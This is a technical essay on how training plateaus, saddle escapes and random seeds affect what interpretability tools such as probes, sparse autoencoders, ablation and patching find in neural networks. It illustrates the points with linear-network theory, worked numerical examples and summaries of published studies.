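# Whether training plateaus and saddle escapes change what interpretability tools find

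## What interpretability tools read, and why the moment and the run might matter

Interpretability researchers look inside neural networks to find out which properties of an input a network represents and which internal components produce a given output. They usually study one saved copy of one network, taken at one moment in its training. But training is often uneven. The error may hardly change for a long stretch and then fall quickly. Two networks that differ only in their random starting conditions can also end up doing the same job with different internal parts. A finding might therefore depend on when the copy was saved and on the training run that produced it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static, and warn that an explanation that holds at one point in training may fail at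 another.

### Training, checkpoints and runs

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable weights. Given an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the previous layer's activations, and the last layer gives the output. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones.

Models are usually trained by gradient descent. For each weight, the gradient measures how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Each training step moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the steps are small where the gradient is small.

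A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. A run is one complete training, and the seed is the number that fixes its random choices. Many studies of training rely on the Pythia suite, a family of open language models. Each original Pythia run takes 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one every thousand steps. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five model sizes, using the same code, settings and text but different seeds. Changing the seed changed the starting weights and how the software packed documents into training batches.

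### Plateaus and saddles

A network with one hidden unit and only two weights can produce a plateau. The first weight, a, multiplies the input x to give the hidden activation ax, and the second, b, multiplies that to give the output abx. If the correct output is x, training should bring ab to 1, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved a more general version of this system in full in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

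We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape, with a increasing to the east and b to the north. The loss is zero along two curved valleys, one in the north-east that passes through (1, 1) and one in the south-west that passes through (−1, −1). Between them, at the centre, both weights are zero and the loss is ½. The gradient there is also zero, but the ground falls to the north-east and south-west and rises to the north-west and south-east. This makes the centre a saddle, like the top of a mountain pass.

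Gradient descent moves a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). Each weight's speed is proportional to the size of the other, so when both are tiny neither moves much. At a = b = 0.01 the loss is 0.4999 and each weight moves at a rate of about 0.01. At a = b = 0.5 the rate is 0.375, about 37 times faster. A run that starts near the centre therefore spends a long time on a plateau, where the loss hardly changes, before it drops into a valley. The plateau is metastable because the run eventually leaves it.

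The seed determines which side of the saddle a run starts on, and so which valley it ends in. At (1, 1) and (−1, −1) the network computes the same function, but the hidden activation is x at the first point and −x at the second. Someone who found in one run that the hidden unit is positive for positive inputs would find the reverse in a run that ended in the other valley.

Large networks have many saddles. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes near a series of them, slowing at each and then quickly learning something new. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) trace this pattern in several kinds of network, but they also note that the same architectures can train smoothly from different starting weights. Stages are common, but an interpretability researcher can't assume that a given network went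 through them.

### Modes and rank

Describing what a network gains when it leaves a plateau requires some linear algebra. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps two inputs to two outputs. If both inputs rise by 1, both outputs rise by 3. If the first input rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, the outputs change by the same amounts. These two patterns are the modes of the map, and their strengths, 3 and 1, are its singular values. Every matrix splits into independent modes like these, each pairing one input direction with one output direction.

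Here the stronger mode contributes a matrix whose entries are all 1.5, and the weaker one contributes the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). These two matrices add up to the original. The rank of a map is the number of modes it uses, so this map has rank two.

Suppose a network has learned only the stronger mode. Its map has rank one, and it returns (1.5, 1.5) whether the first input alone is switched on or the second alone, so its output doesn't show which one was on. The finished network separates the two cases easily. Linear networks that start from small weights pass through this halfway state because they learn their strong modes first. A checkpoint from that stage would support the claim that the network treats the two inputs alike, which would be false a little later in training.

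### What each tool can establish

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable from that layer, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A powerful probe may also learn to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and measuring how much better it does on the real ones. A probe's failure doesn't show that the property is absent, because the property may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

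A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each dictionary entry, or feature, will stand for only one. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once. Researchers don't have to choose a property in advance. After training, people or language models label a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

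A good reconstruction shows that the dictionary is one workable description of the activations. It does not show that these features are the network's own units, because other dictionaries may describe the activations just as well. The labels are also weaker evidence than they look. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which automatic labels scored well even on random structure.

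Ablation and patching intervene on the computation. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero. Patching replaces its activations with those from another input. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to name the city of the Colosseum. If a researcher copies in one component's activations from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component has a causal role in the answer. Researchers use such tests to find circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. An observed effect holds only for the inputs and replacement the researcher tried. Finding no effect is less informative, since the network may have a second route to the same output.

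Joshi and colleagues sort these claims with a scheme from causal inference, in which correlation alone cannot support a claim about the effect of an intervention. Their running example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from one layer shows that refusal is decodable there, but an earlier layer might encode a different concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect under the tested conditions. That is not enough to call the layer *the* refusal mechanism, or to expect the effect to survive new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

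The distinction matters because probing and patching can give conflicting results on the same activations. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count up to ten simple shapes. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each patch of the image, and they transplanted these between an image with two objects and a copy with one object removed. In the middle layers, transplanting the activations of the object that both images shared switched the answer from one to two, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. In the final layers, probes read the count from the object patches with over 90 percent accuracy, but transplanting those activations did not change the answer. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. All the experiments used a single checkpoint from after the network had reached perfect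 accuracy, so they leave open whether probing and patching would conflict in the same way in these layers earlier in training.

The two-weight network suggests that whether leaving a plateau changes what interpretability tools find may depend on the tool. On the plateau, with both weights at 0.01, the hidden activation is 0.01x. A probe can rescale what it reads, so it recovers x perfectly, while ablating the hidden unit removes an output of only 0.0001x. After the loss falls and the run reaches the valley at (1, 1), the probe does exactly as well as before, but ablation now removes an output of x. In a large network, other activity might well obscure the faint signal on the plateau, which would make the contrast less clear.

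### Three questions to ask of a finding

There is a reasonable case for ignoring which run a checkpoint came from and when in training it was saved, since a checkpoint is a fixed object that researchers can study as it is. If a company deploys a particular set of weights, a correct finding about those weights is a finding about the deployed system, whatever another run would have produced. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, accepts that generalization is no concern for someone who only wants to characterise an individual model. Generalization might also matter less if automated methods could analyse each new model from scratch.

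Many published claims cover more than the one network studied. They are about "the model", meaning every network that the same training recipe would produce, or about how transformers (the architecture behind current language models) perform some task. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish conclusions about an artifact, the checkpoint tested, from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. They studied BERT, a Google language model that had by then featured in thousands of papers, most of them based on a handful of released checkpoints. With only one checkpoint, it is hard to know how much of a result is due to BERT's design and how much to chance in that training run. It is an empirical question how serious this problem is. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that conclusions from single runs may mislead, yet their own fifty runs mostly developed in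 very similar ways.

It helps to split the problem into three questions.

A finding at one checkpoint may not hold at a later one, because training can change the directions in which a network encodes a property even when the network still encodes it. According to Barez and colleagues, this is why a probe or SAE from one checkpoint works less well on another. If an old probe fails on new weights, the old direction no longer works, but finding out whether the information is gone requires training a new probe.

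Whether a finding holds in another run depends on what counts as the same finding. Trott suggests that components in two runs might correspond in what they do, when they form, where they sit, how they connect to other components, or which region of weight space they occupy. Components can match in some of these ways and not in others. Across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, Trott found that attention heads (components that move information between words) which focus on the preceding token emerged at about the same point in training, but not reliably in the same layer. The finding that such heads exist would therefore carry over from one run to the next, though their location in, say, layer 3 might not.

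A difference between two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may come from the fitting rather than the model, because fitting an SAE is a random process. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers refit an SAE on the same data with a new seed, often fewer than half of the features recur. Any comparison between checkpoints or runs needs this overlap as a baseline. Suppose SAEs from two checkpoints share 45 percent of their features. If two SAEs from the same checkpoint also share 45 percent, the comparison gives no evidence that training changed anything. If the two from the same checkpoint share 90 percent, most of the difference between checkpoints lies in the network.

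## Linear networks learn one pattern at a time

A network with two weights has one mode to learn and so one plateau, while a linear network with many hidden units has several of each. Under some simplifying assumptions, theorists can calculate exactly what the larger network has learned at every moment of training. They can therefore calculate what an interpretability tool would find at any checkpoint and compare it with what the tool would find in the finished network.

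### The equation for one mode

In a 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues studied a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. The first layer turns the input x into hidden activations W₁x, and the second turns those into the output W₂W₁x. They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance. The network then has to learn the matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs, and each mode of that matrix has a strength s.

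They also chose starting weights that give every mode its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others. The modes then don't interact. Each behaves like a separate two-weight network, in which a weight p carries the input pattern into the hidden layer and a weight q carries it on to the output pattern. The network's current strength for the mode is a = pq, which training has to raise to s. With small steps, gradient descent gives

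τ dp/dt = q(s − a) and τ dq/dt = p(s − a),

where the constant τ depends on the learning rate. If the weights start balanced, meaning p = q, they stay equal, so a = p² and da/dt = 2p dp/dt. Substituting gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The factor (s − a) is the remaining error, and the factor a produces the plateau, as in the two-weight network. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)),

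where a₀ is the starting strength. The mode reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

Strong modes come first because s is in the denominator. The starting strength matters only through a logarithm.

With τ = 1, three modes with strengths 4, 2 and 1 that all start at a₀ = 0.001 reach half strength at about 1.04, 1.90 and 3.45. If they start at 0.000001, the times are about 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91, so a start a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the wait. The starting value doesn't affect how long a mode takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final strength s. That time is (τ/2s) ln 81, or 0.55, 1.10 and 2.20 for the three modes. With the larger start, the third mode passes 10 percent slightly before the second passes 90, so their rises overlap. With the smaller start, the third passes 10 percent about 1.6 time units after the second passes 90. Distinct plateaus therefore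 need small starting weights as well as modes of different strength.

Learning one mode at a time also requires the second layer. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), a later paper, compares this network with one that has a single layer of weights. In the single-layer network, each mode follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) if it starts from zero, so all modes reach half strength together, at about 0.69τ. A halfway checkpoint of that network has the same modes in the same proportions as the finished one, whereas a halfway checkpoint of the two-layer network has some modes nearly complete and others hardly begun.

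Real training doesn't start from such convenient weights. The 2013 paper compared the formula with simulations that started from small random weights, on a task with 32 inputs and 1,000 output features, and found a reasonable match. A version with a nonlinear hidden layer behaved similarly, although Saxe and colleagues expected that to depend on the task. Training on random batches also adds noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this noise changes how long each transition takes but not the order. In the paper's six-layer linear network, five modes still appeared from strongest to weakest, but later than without the noise.

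### An audit halfway through training

Suppose a researcher saves a checkpoint at t = 1.5 from the run with a₀ = 0.001, then removes one mode at a time by deleting its direction from the hidden activations. Each mode contributes ½(s − a)² to the loss before removal and ½s² after it. The table compares the resulting rise in loss with the rise the same test would give after training has finished.

| Final strength of mode | Strength at t = 1.5 | Rise in loss if removed at t = 1.5 | Rise in loss if removed after training |
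|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.90 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The result for the strongest mode holds for the rest of training. The result for the weakest mode is correct for this checkpoint, but that mode is about 25 times as important by the end of training.

Training time doesn't determine the stage either. At t = 1.5 in the run that started at 0.000001, the strongest mode has reached only 0.16, and removing it raises the loss by 0.61 instead of 8.0. Much smaller differences in starting strength also matter if the checkpoint falls in the middle of a transition. If another seed doubles the second mode's starting strength from 0.001 to 0.002, that mode has strength 0.58 at t = 1.5, and removing it raises the loss by 0.99 instead of 0.62. After training, removing it raises the loss by 2.0 in both runs. Two runs that give different results at the same step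 may differ only because one is slightly ahead of the other.

A linear probe, by contrast, recovers all three patterns perfectly from the same checkpoint. Along each mode's hidden direction, the activation is the input pattern multiplied by √a, which at t = 1.5 is 1.98, 0.58 and 0.14 for the three modes. As in the two-weight network, this scaling doesn't affect the probe. A probe on the untrained network would also get a perfect score if there are at least as many hidden units as inputs, because a random W₁ then almost surely loses no information.

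The probe and ablation results are consistent because the weaker patterns are present in the hidden activations, but the network so far passes little of them on to the output.

Noise brings the two closer together. If each hidden activation carries random noise with standard deviation 0.1, the best linear probe explains 9 percent of the variance in each of the three input patterns at the start of training, and 99.7, 97 and 66 percent at t = 1.5. With noise, the probe therefore detects the stages, but it does so early. It finds the second mode almost fully present when removing that mode still has less than a third of its eventual effect.

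A partly trained network can also make mistakes that appear in neither the data nor the finished network. The 2018 paper gives an example with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode is common to all four, and the other three separate animals from plants, the canary from the salmon, and the oak from the rose. Only the canary can fly. In the finished network, the common mode adds a quarter to the salmon's score for "can fly", the animal–plant mode adds another quarter, and the canary–salmon mode subtracts a half. Saxe and colleagues showed that the network learns the broad distinctions first because they are stronger. The salmon's score therefore rises to as much as about a half during training, then falls back to zero as the network learns the canary–salmon mode.

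A researcher who studied that stage could trace the mistake to the animal–plant mode and report that this mode pushes all animals towards "can fly". The report would still be true after training, but another mode now cancels that effect on the salmon, so the researcher could no longer use the report alone to predict what the network outputs for the salmon.

### Why hidden units differ between runs

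A mode is a direction in the hidden layer, and it need not coincide with any single unit. For small balanced starts, the solution at each moment has the form

W₁ = R√A Vᵀ and W₂ = U√A Rᵀ.

The columns of V are the input patterns, the columns of U are the output patterns, and A holds the current strengths. The matrix R is a rotation (or reflection) of the hidden layer. It cancels when W₂ multiplies W₁, so it doesn't affect the output or the loss. Nothing in the data favours one R over another, and the random starting weights determine which one a run gets.

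For example, a trained network might have two hidden units and two modes, of strengths 4 and 2. In one run, R happens to give each unit its own mode, so removing one unit raises the loss by 8 and removing the other raises it by 2. In a second run, R is a 45-degree rotation, so each unit carries an equal mixture of both modes, and removing either unit raises the loss by 4.5. The two networks compute the same function and may have learned the same modes at the same times, but a researcher who ablated units would report one dominant unit in the first run and two equally important ones in the second. Ablating the modes instead would raise the loss by 8 and 2 in both runs.

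In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every setting of the weights that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network. Among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, the hidden activations are the same up to a rotation or reflection. Training from small, balanced initial weights leads to these solutions. Rotations and reflections don't change how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs, so researchers can compare these networks using a matrix of those similarities.

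Other solutions are much less constrained. Braun and colleagues found weights that perfectly solve a task about a hierarchy of items, yet give the items hidden activations that form an elephant when plotted as points. A researcher could learn almost nothing about the task from the resulting similarity matrix. Robustness to noise in the weights rules out such solutions, but good performance on new examples and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. So even if two runs perform equally well on every test, a researcher needs some other reason, such as small starting weights, to expect their similarity matrices to agree.

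Only linear layers allow arbitrary rotations of their units. A nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero, acts on each unit separately, so rotating the units before it generally changes the function. Reordering the units or rescaling them by positive factors still leaves the function unchanged if the next layer's weights are adjusted to match. Linear theory therefore probably overstates how arbitrary single units are in ordinary networks, although a unit's index in the layer is arbitrary in both linear and ordinary networks.

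### Directions settle before strengths grow

The mode equation assumed that each mode already had its own direction at the start. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, showed how a network can get close to this condition from small random weights. They first considered a network with a single output, which has one input direction to learn. While the weights are tiny, the output is almost zero, so the error is nearly equal to the target. Both layers then grow exponentially along the target direction, while the rest of the initial random weights hardly change. With τ = 1, the growing part dominates after a time of about 1/s.

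The loss has barely moved by then because the output is still a product of two small quantities. The loss falls only at around time (1/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ² sets the variance of the starting weights. A smaller σ delays this fall but not the weights' alignment with a direction. Atanasov and colleagues named this effect silent alignment.

They also tested it in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. They tracked the network's internal changes with its tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example would alter the output for another. The kernel had aligned with the labels by about time 50, but the loss only began to move at about 300, so the network was adapting to the task during the plateau with almost no visible gain in performance.

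With several modes, the effect is clean only if the weakest mode aligns before the network learns the strongest. This condition is hard to meet in the three-mode example. The weakest mode takes a time of about 1 to align, and the strongest reaches half strength at 1.04 with the larger start and 1.90 with the smaller. Alignment and learning overlap in the first case and are only modestly separated in the second.

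Inputs that are correlated or have unequal variances cause a more serious problem. Early in training, the first layer aligns with the target direction as distorted by the input covariance, and it must then turn towards the true direction while the loss is falling. Take two inputs with variances 4 and 1 and a target that weights them equally. The early direction is (4, 1) and the final one is (1, 1), which is 31 degrees away. A direction found on the plateau would be outdated soon after the network left it. When Atanasov and colleagues varied how strongly they whitened a set of photographs, the kernel settled early for nearly whitened images but kept changing during the fall in loss for the others. Silent alignment therefore gives little reason to trust directions found on a plateau in a network trained on natural data.

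Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, extended the theory to networks that learn a very large number of modes, again with whitened inputs. Their networks start with W₂ at zero and W₁ small and random. As the starting scale shrinks, the directions still align in a fixed time, but the strengths and the loss stay at their initial values for longer. Modes of similar strength are harder to tell apart. For a pair with strengths 4 and 2, the squared error in separating their directions shrinks roughly as e^(−4t), but for strengths of 2.1 and 2 it shrinks only as e^(−0.2t). A tool might therefore recover the space spanned by a group of modes long before it can recover the individual modes.

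These networks have fewer hidden units than inputs, so probe results change a great deal during the plateau, unlike in the wider network. When a random layer of 50 units receives 100 whitened inputs, a linear probe can recover, on average, about half the variance of any given input pattern. During silent alignment the layer turns towards the strongest modes, and the probe's score for those patterns rises towards 100 percent. If the data contain more than 50 modes, the layer cannot represent the weaker ones, and the probe's score for them falls towards zero. Ablation would show almost no effect during this period, because the output is still close to zero.

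A network can learn in stages even when its loss curve is smooth. Martin and colleagues found that at time t the network has learned roughly the modes stronger than ln(1/ρ)/2t, where ρ measures the starting scale. As this threshold falls, the loss drops in steps if there are only a few modes. With very many closely spaced modes, the steps merge into a steady decline, although the network still learns the strong modes before the weak ones. They conclude that the loss alone is a poor guide to when a network learns features.

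### How much of the saddle sequence is proved

The plateaus in these networks correspond to saddles at which some of the modes are missing. According to a survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), every point of zero gradient that is not a global minimum is a saddle. Three modes can be present or missing in eight combinations, which give seven kinds of saddle and one kind of minimum. Training from small weights passes near only three of the seven saddles. For modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, the loss is 10.5 at the saddle with no mode present, 2.5 at the one with the strongest mode, and 0.5 at the one with the two strongest. Zhang and colleagues explain that the network learns modes one at a time because, near a saddle, each missing mode grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its strength, so the strongest soon outgrows the others.

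In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved that the first step of this sequence also occurs in deeper linear networks, with random starting weights scaled towards zero instead of the special ones. For a broad class of loss functions, training leaves the saddle at the origin along the path that a network with one unit per hidden layer would take, up to a rotation, and then approaches a saddle of rank one. The proof requires the gradient at the origin to have a single strongest mode. The result holds with probability one for networks with up to three layers of weights, and with probability at least one half for deeper ones.

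Jacot and colleagues conjecture that training then continues through saddles of rising rank until it reaches a minimum, and their simulations agree. For the first step, they could rely on random starting weights to avoid the rare directions from which a run fails to escape in the usual way. They could not show that a run arriving at the second saddle also avoids such directions. In networks with more than two layers of weights, the later saddles also have a different shape from the first, so the same argument doesn't directly apply. Martin and colleagues prove the whole sequence for networks with two layers of weights, whitened inputs and their particular choice of starting weights, and they credit the result largely to earlier work.

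In deeper networks, the length of the first plateau also depends more strongly on the scale of the initial weights. Halving that scale adds a fixed amount of time to the plateau in a two-layer network, but makes it about four times as long in a four-layer network. If the initial weights are large enough, a wide network starts close to a minimum and far from any saddle, and trains without plateaus or a bias toward low rank.

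If the conjecture is right, training runs that start from very small weights follow the same path apart from a rotation of the hidden units. Results about which modes are present at a given plateau would then carry over to another seed, but results about particular units would not. Jacot and colleagues found some support for this in simulations with ten seeds, where the loss curves of four-layer networks were more alike across seeds when the networks were wider.

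### When a network drops what it has learned

With whitened inputs and balanced weights, a mode's strength only rises, so a mode found at one checkpoint remains at all later ones. This can fail when the inputs are correlated. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied a simpler architecture in which each input has its own pair of weights and the network adds up the results. For almost any data, they derived and proved the complete sequence of saddles and the times of the jumps between them, in the limit as the starting weights approach zero. The hidden units in this architecture can't rotate because each is tied to one input.

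In one of their examples, the correct weights on two correlated inputs are −0.2 and 2. The network starts at (0, 0) and jumps first to (0.2, 0). The first weight has the wrong sign because it partly makes up for the second input, which the network isn't using yet. The network then jumps to (0, 1.6), where it uses only the second input, before reaching (−0.2, 2).

Ablating the first input would accurately measure its effect at every plateau, but the result would differ each time. Removing the input would lower the output for positive inputs on the second plateau, do nothing on the third, and raise the output at the end. Pesme and Flammarion derive the detour from the way the training pressure on each input builds up. That pressure changes continuously, so the first weight can't jump from positive to negative and must stay at zero for a while. A researcher who had seen only the second and third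 plateaus might reasonably conclude that the network had discarded the first input for good.

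## When nonlinear networks learn in stages, and when they do not

At each plateau, the rank of a linear network's map shows how much the network has learned. Most networks also have nonlinear layers, and rank can't fully describe the functions they compute, so Zhang and colleagues count units instead. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary hidden layer, a kernel (a small filter that slides across the input) in a convolutional layer, or a head in an attention layer. In their theory, a network that learns in stages spends each plateau near a solution that a network with fewer units could also represent. An interpretability tool applied during a plateau would therefore be analyzing a large network that behaves much like a smaller one.

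### Small networks inside large ones

Suppose a network with a single hidden neuron trains until its gradient is zero. The neuron has incoming weights u and an outgoing weight v, and some loss remains because one neuron can't fit the data. A network with two hidden neurons computes the same function if both neurons have incoming weights u and each has an outgoing weight of v/2. Its gradient is also zero, because each outgoing weight has the same gradient as v had, and each set of incoming weights has half the gradient that u had. The wider network could usually reduce its loss by making its two neurons different, so this point is usually a saddle.

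Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any number of layers, every point of zero gradient reappears like this in wider versions of the same network. There are often several ways to add the extra unit. It can copy an existing unit, as above, or have all its weights set to zero, if that makes its output zero. In a ReLU network it can also be a positive multiple of an existing unit, and in a linear network it can be a weighted sum of several existing units.

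Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. Each of these constraints makes the network act as if it had one fewer unit. If a small push away from a saddle breaks only one constraint, training can add only one effective unit. It then approaches a new point of zero gradient, which is another saddle unless the network now has enough effective units to fit the data.

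Random starting weights satisfy these constraints only approximately. A network leaves a saddle when the small deviations grow, and without them it would stay there. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) saw this in a simplified one-layer transformer that had to predict a token from three groups of earlier positions. When all the attention heads started out identical, the model learned to use one group but never the other two.

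An extra unit adds something different in each architecture. In a linear network, it adds one mode, so the number of effective units equals the rank. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other, so each distinct neuron adds one kink to the function. In a convolutional network, an extra unit adds one distinct kernel, and in an attention network, it adds one distinct head.

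Zhang and colleagues trained six kinds of two-layer network on tasks that needed two units, and each plateaued at a solution that needed only one. In the ReLU network, the neurons had aligned with a single direction and produced the output together. In the attention network, one head had large weights and the rest had weights close to zero. Ablating single components would give very different results at these two plateaus, even though both networks had learned one unit's worth of the task. If fifty neurons contribute equally, removing one of them takes away 2 percent of the output, whereas removing the one active head takes away nearly all of it.

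### Two causes of stages

For a network to break one constraint at a time, something must grow much faster than everything else. Zhang and colleagues find two ways this can happen. Which one applies depends on how many weights the network multiplies together within a unit.

Modes grow exponentially near a saddle in a two-layer linear network because each unit multiplies an incoming weight by an outgoing one. Each mode grows at the same rate in every unit, so all the units align with the strongest mode together. If the weights start at a small scale ε, then by the time the strongest mode (strength s₁) reaches a size of about 1, the next strongest (strength s₂) has reached roughly ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With ε = 0.0001 and strengths of 4 and 2, this is 0.01, so the stages are well separated. With strengths of 4 and 3.6, it is 0.4, so the network learns the two modes almost together.

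An attention head multiplies three sets of weights. Its query and key weights determine which positions it reads from, and its value weights determine what it passes on. Zhang and colleagues analysed linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that normally turns the match between queries and keys into proportions. With three factors, each grows in proportion to the product of the other two. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

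dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

Suppose two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008. The first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is still at 0.038. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the second would be at 0.8 by then. A small random difference in the starting weights therefore determines which head learns first, and the others stay near zero until a later stage.

The two causes lead to different predictions about adding units. It should make little difference to a linear network that already has enough units. In linear attention it should shorten the plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together. If the second head above had started at 0.0099, it would have reached 0.5 by t = 99. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues agreed with both predictions.

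When all the modes in the data were made equally strong, the linear network kept its first plateau but lost the later ones, jumping straight to the full solution. Linear attention kept its later plateaus because its heads still had different starting weights, but those plateaus became shorter. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both kinds of network. At intermediate weight scales, the plateaus were faint, but the networks still learned roughly in order of complexity.

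Some evidence also comes from real images. Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The loss fell twice, and each fall coincided with the growth of one singular value in the first layer. The third largest singular value stayed close to zero. The middle plateau lasted longer for pairs harder to distinguish. In the linear network, the mode strength that governs this plateau was 3.90 for zeros and ones but only 1.38 for threes and fives.

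### What should change with the seed

We can infer from the theory that when some patterns in the data are stronger than others, networks trained from different seeds should learn them in the same order. Which head or neuron learns a given pattern should vary across seeds, because it depends on the starting weights and the units are otherwise interchangeable.

Experiments by Yüksel and colleagues on transformers with the usual softmax fit this account. In their main task, three groups of positions differed in how much they affected the next token. At first, all three heads attended to the most important group. Later, one head moved to the second group while the other two stayed. By the end, each head attended to a different group. Someone who examined the early checkpoint would have found three heads with the same function, and could not have told from the data which would move first.

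When Yüksel and colleagues made the three groups equally important, random differences between the heads determined which group the model learned first. The model then learned the other two at the same time, so there were two stages instead of three. They also tried overlapping groups, which gave the task several sparse solutions, and the starting weights could influence which one the model found. So the order, and sometimes the solution itself, should recur across runs only to the extent that the data make it more likely than the alternatives.

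The seed should also affect timing, and more so when growth is faster than exponential. In the toy equation, a head that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at t = 99, and one that starts at 0.012 reaches 1 at about t = 82, which is 17 percent sooner. Under exponential growth, the same difference in starting values would save only 4 percent. The length of the next plateau depends on the gap between the two largest starting values, and that gap can vary a lot between seeds. Only repeated training runs can show how much of this carries over to language models.

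### How long the first plateau lasts

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long a deep network waits at its first saddle. Their networks have a single output and smooth activation functions, such as tanh. The first r layers start with small weights of scale ε, and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. Up to a constant factor, the escape time is

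- 1/Γ if r = 1,
- (1/Γ) ln(1/ε) if r = 2,
- (1/Γ) ε^(−(r−2)) if r is 3 or more.

Here Γ measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. It is the length of the average of the input vectors, each first multiplied by its target value.

A chain with one weight per layer shows where the three cases come from. Each small weight grows in proportion to the product of the other r − 1 small weights. Growth is therefore constant in speed for r = 1, exponential for r = 2, and governed by dv/dt = v² for r = 3. The table gives the time a weight in this chain takes to grow from ε to 0.1 when Γ and the product of the remaining weights are both 1.

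| Number of small layers | Time from ε = 0.01 | Time from ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

Earlier work on deep linear networks had made all the layers small, so depth seemed to determine the delay. Rawal and DeWeese show that the number of small layers determines how the delay depends on ε, while total depth, width and activation function affect only the constant. They estimated the constant from a single experiment on handwritten digits and could then predict escape times for other starting scales and targets, and for a set of colour photographs. The theory assumes gradient flow, in which training steps are infinitely small, but the predictions also held for ordinary gradient descent and for training on random batches.

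Even slight differences in starting scale matter when several layers start with small weights. Starting those weights 10 percent smaller, at 0.009 instead of 0.01, lengthens the wait in the chain by about 5 percent with two such layers and by 24 percent with four.

The small layers change by as much as their own size during the escape, while the later layers stay close to their random starting weights. A probe or an SAE fitted to a later layer just after the escape would therefore find directions that depend heavily on the seed, even though the network had begun to learn the task.

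### Several features can leave together

A network can start learning several features at once when it leaves a saddle. Rawal and DeWeese considered targets that combine several nonlinear features, each of which responds to one direction in the input. Near the first saddle the network is almost linear, so it can learn only the linear part of each feature. With a single output, those linear parts add up to one vector, and the network's weights grow along it. All the features then begin to appear in the output together, in proportions that the data and the target determine.

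If two features have strengths 2 and 1 and directions 60 degrees apart, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the network's output at the escape overlaps with the features in the ratio 5 to 4. The overlaps are closer to equal than the strengths are because each feature's direction lies partly along the other's. The ratio should be nearly the same for every seed if the starting weights are small enough.

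At this checkpoint, the network has learned only one dominant combination of inputs, and ablating that direction could not remove one feature and leave the other. A researcher who correlated the output with each feature would wrongly conclude that the network had learned both. Nor could the researcher tell from the output whether the network will later represent the two features separately.

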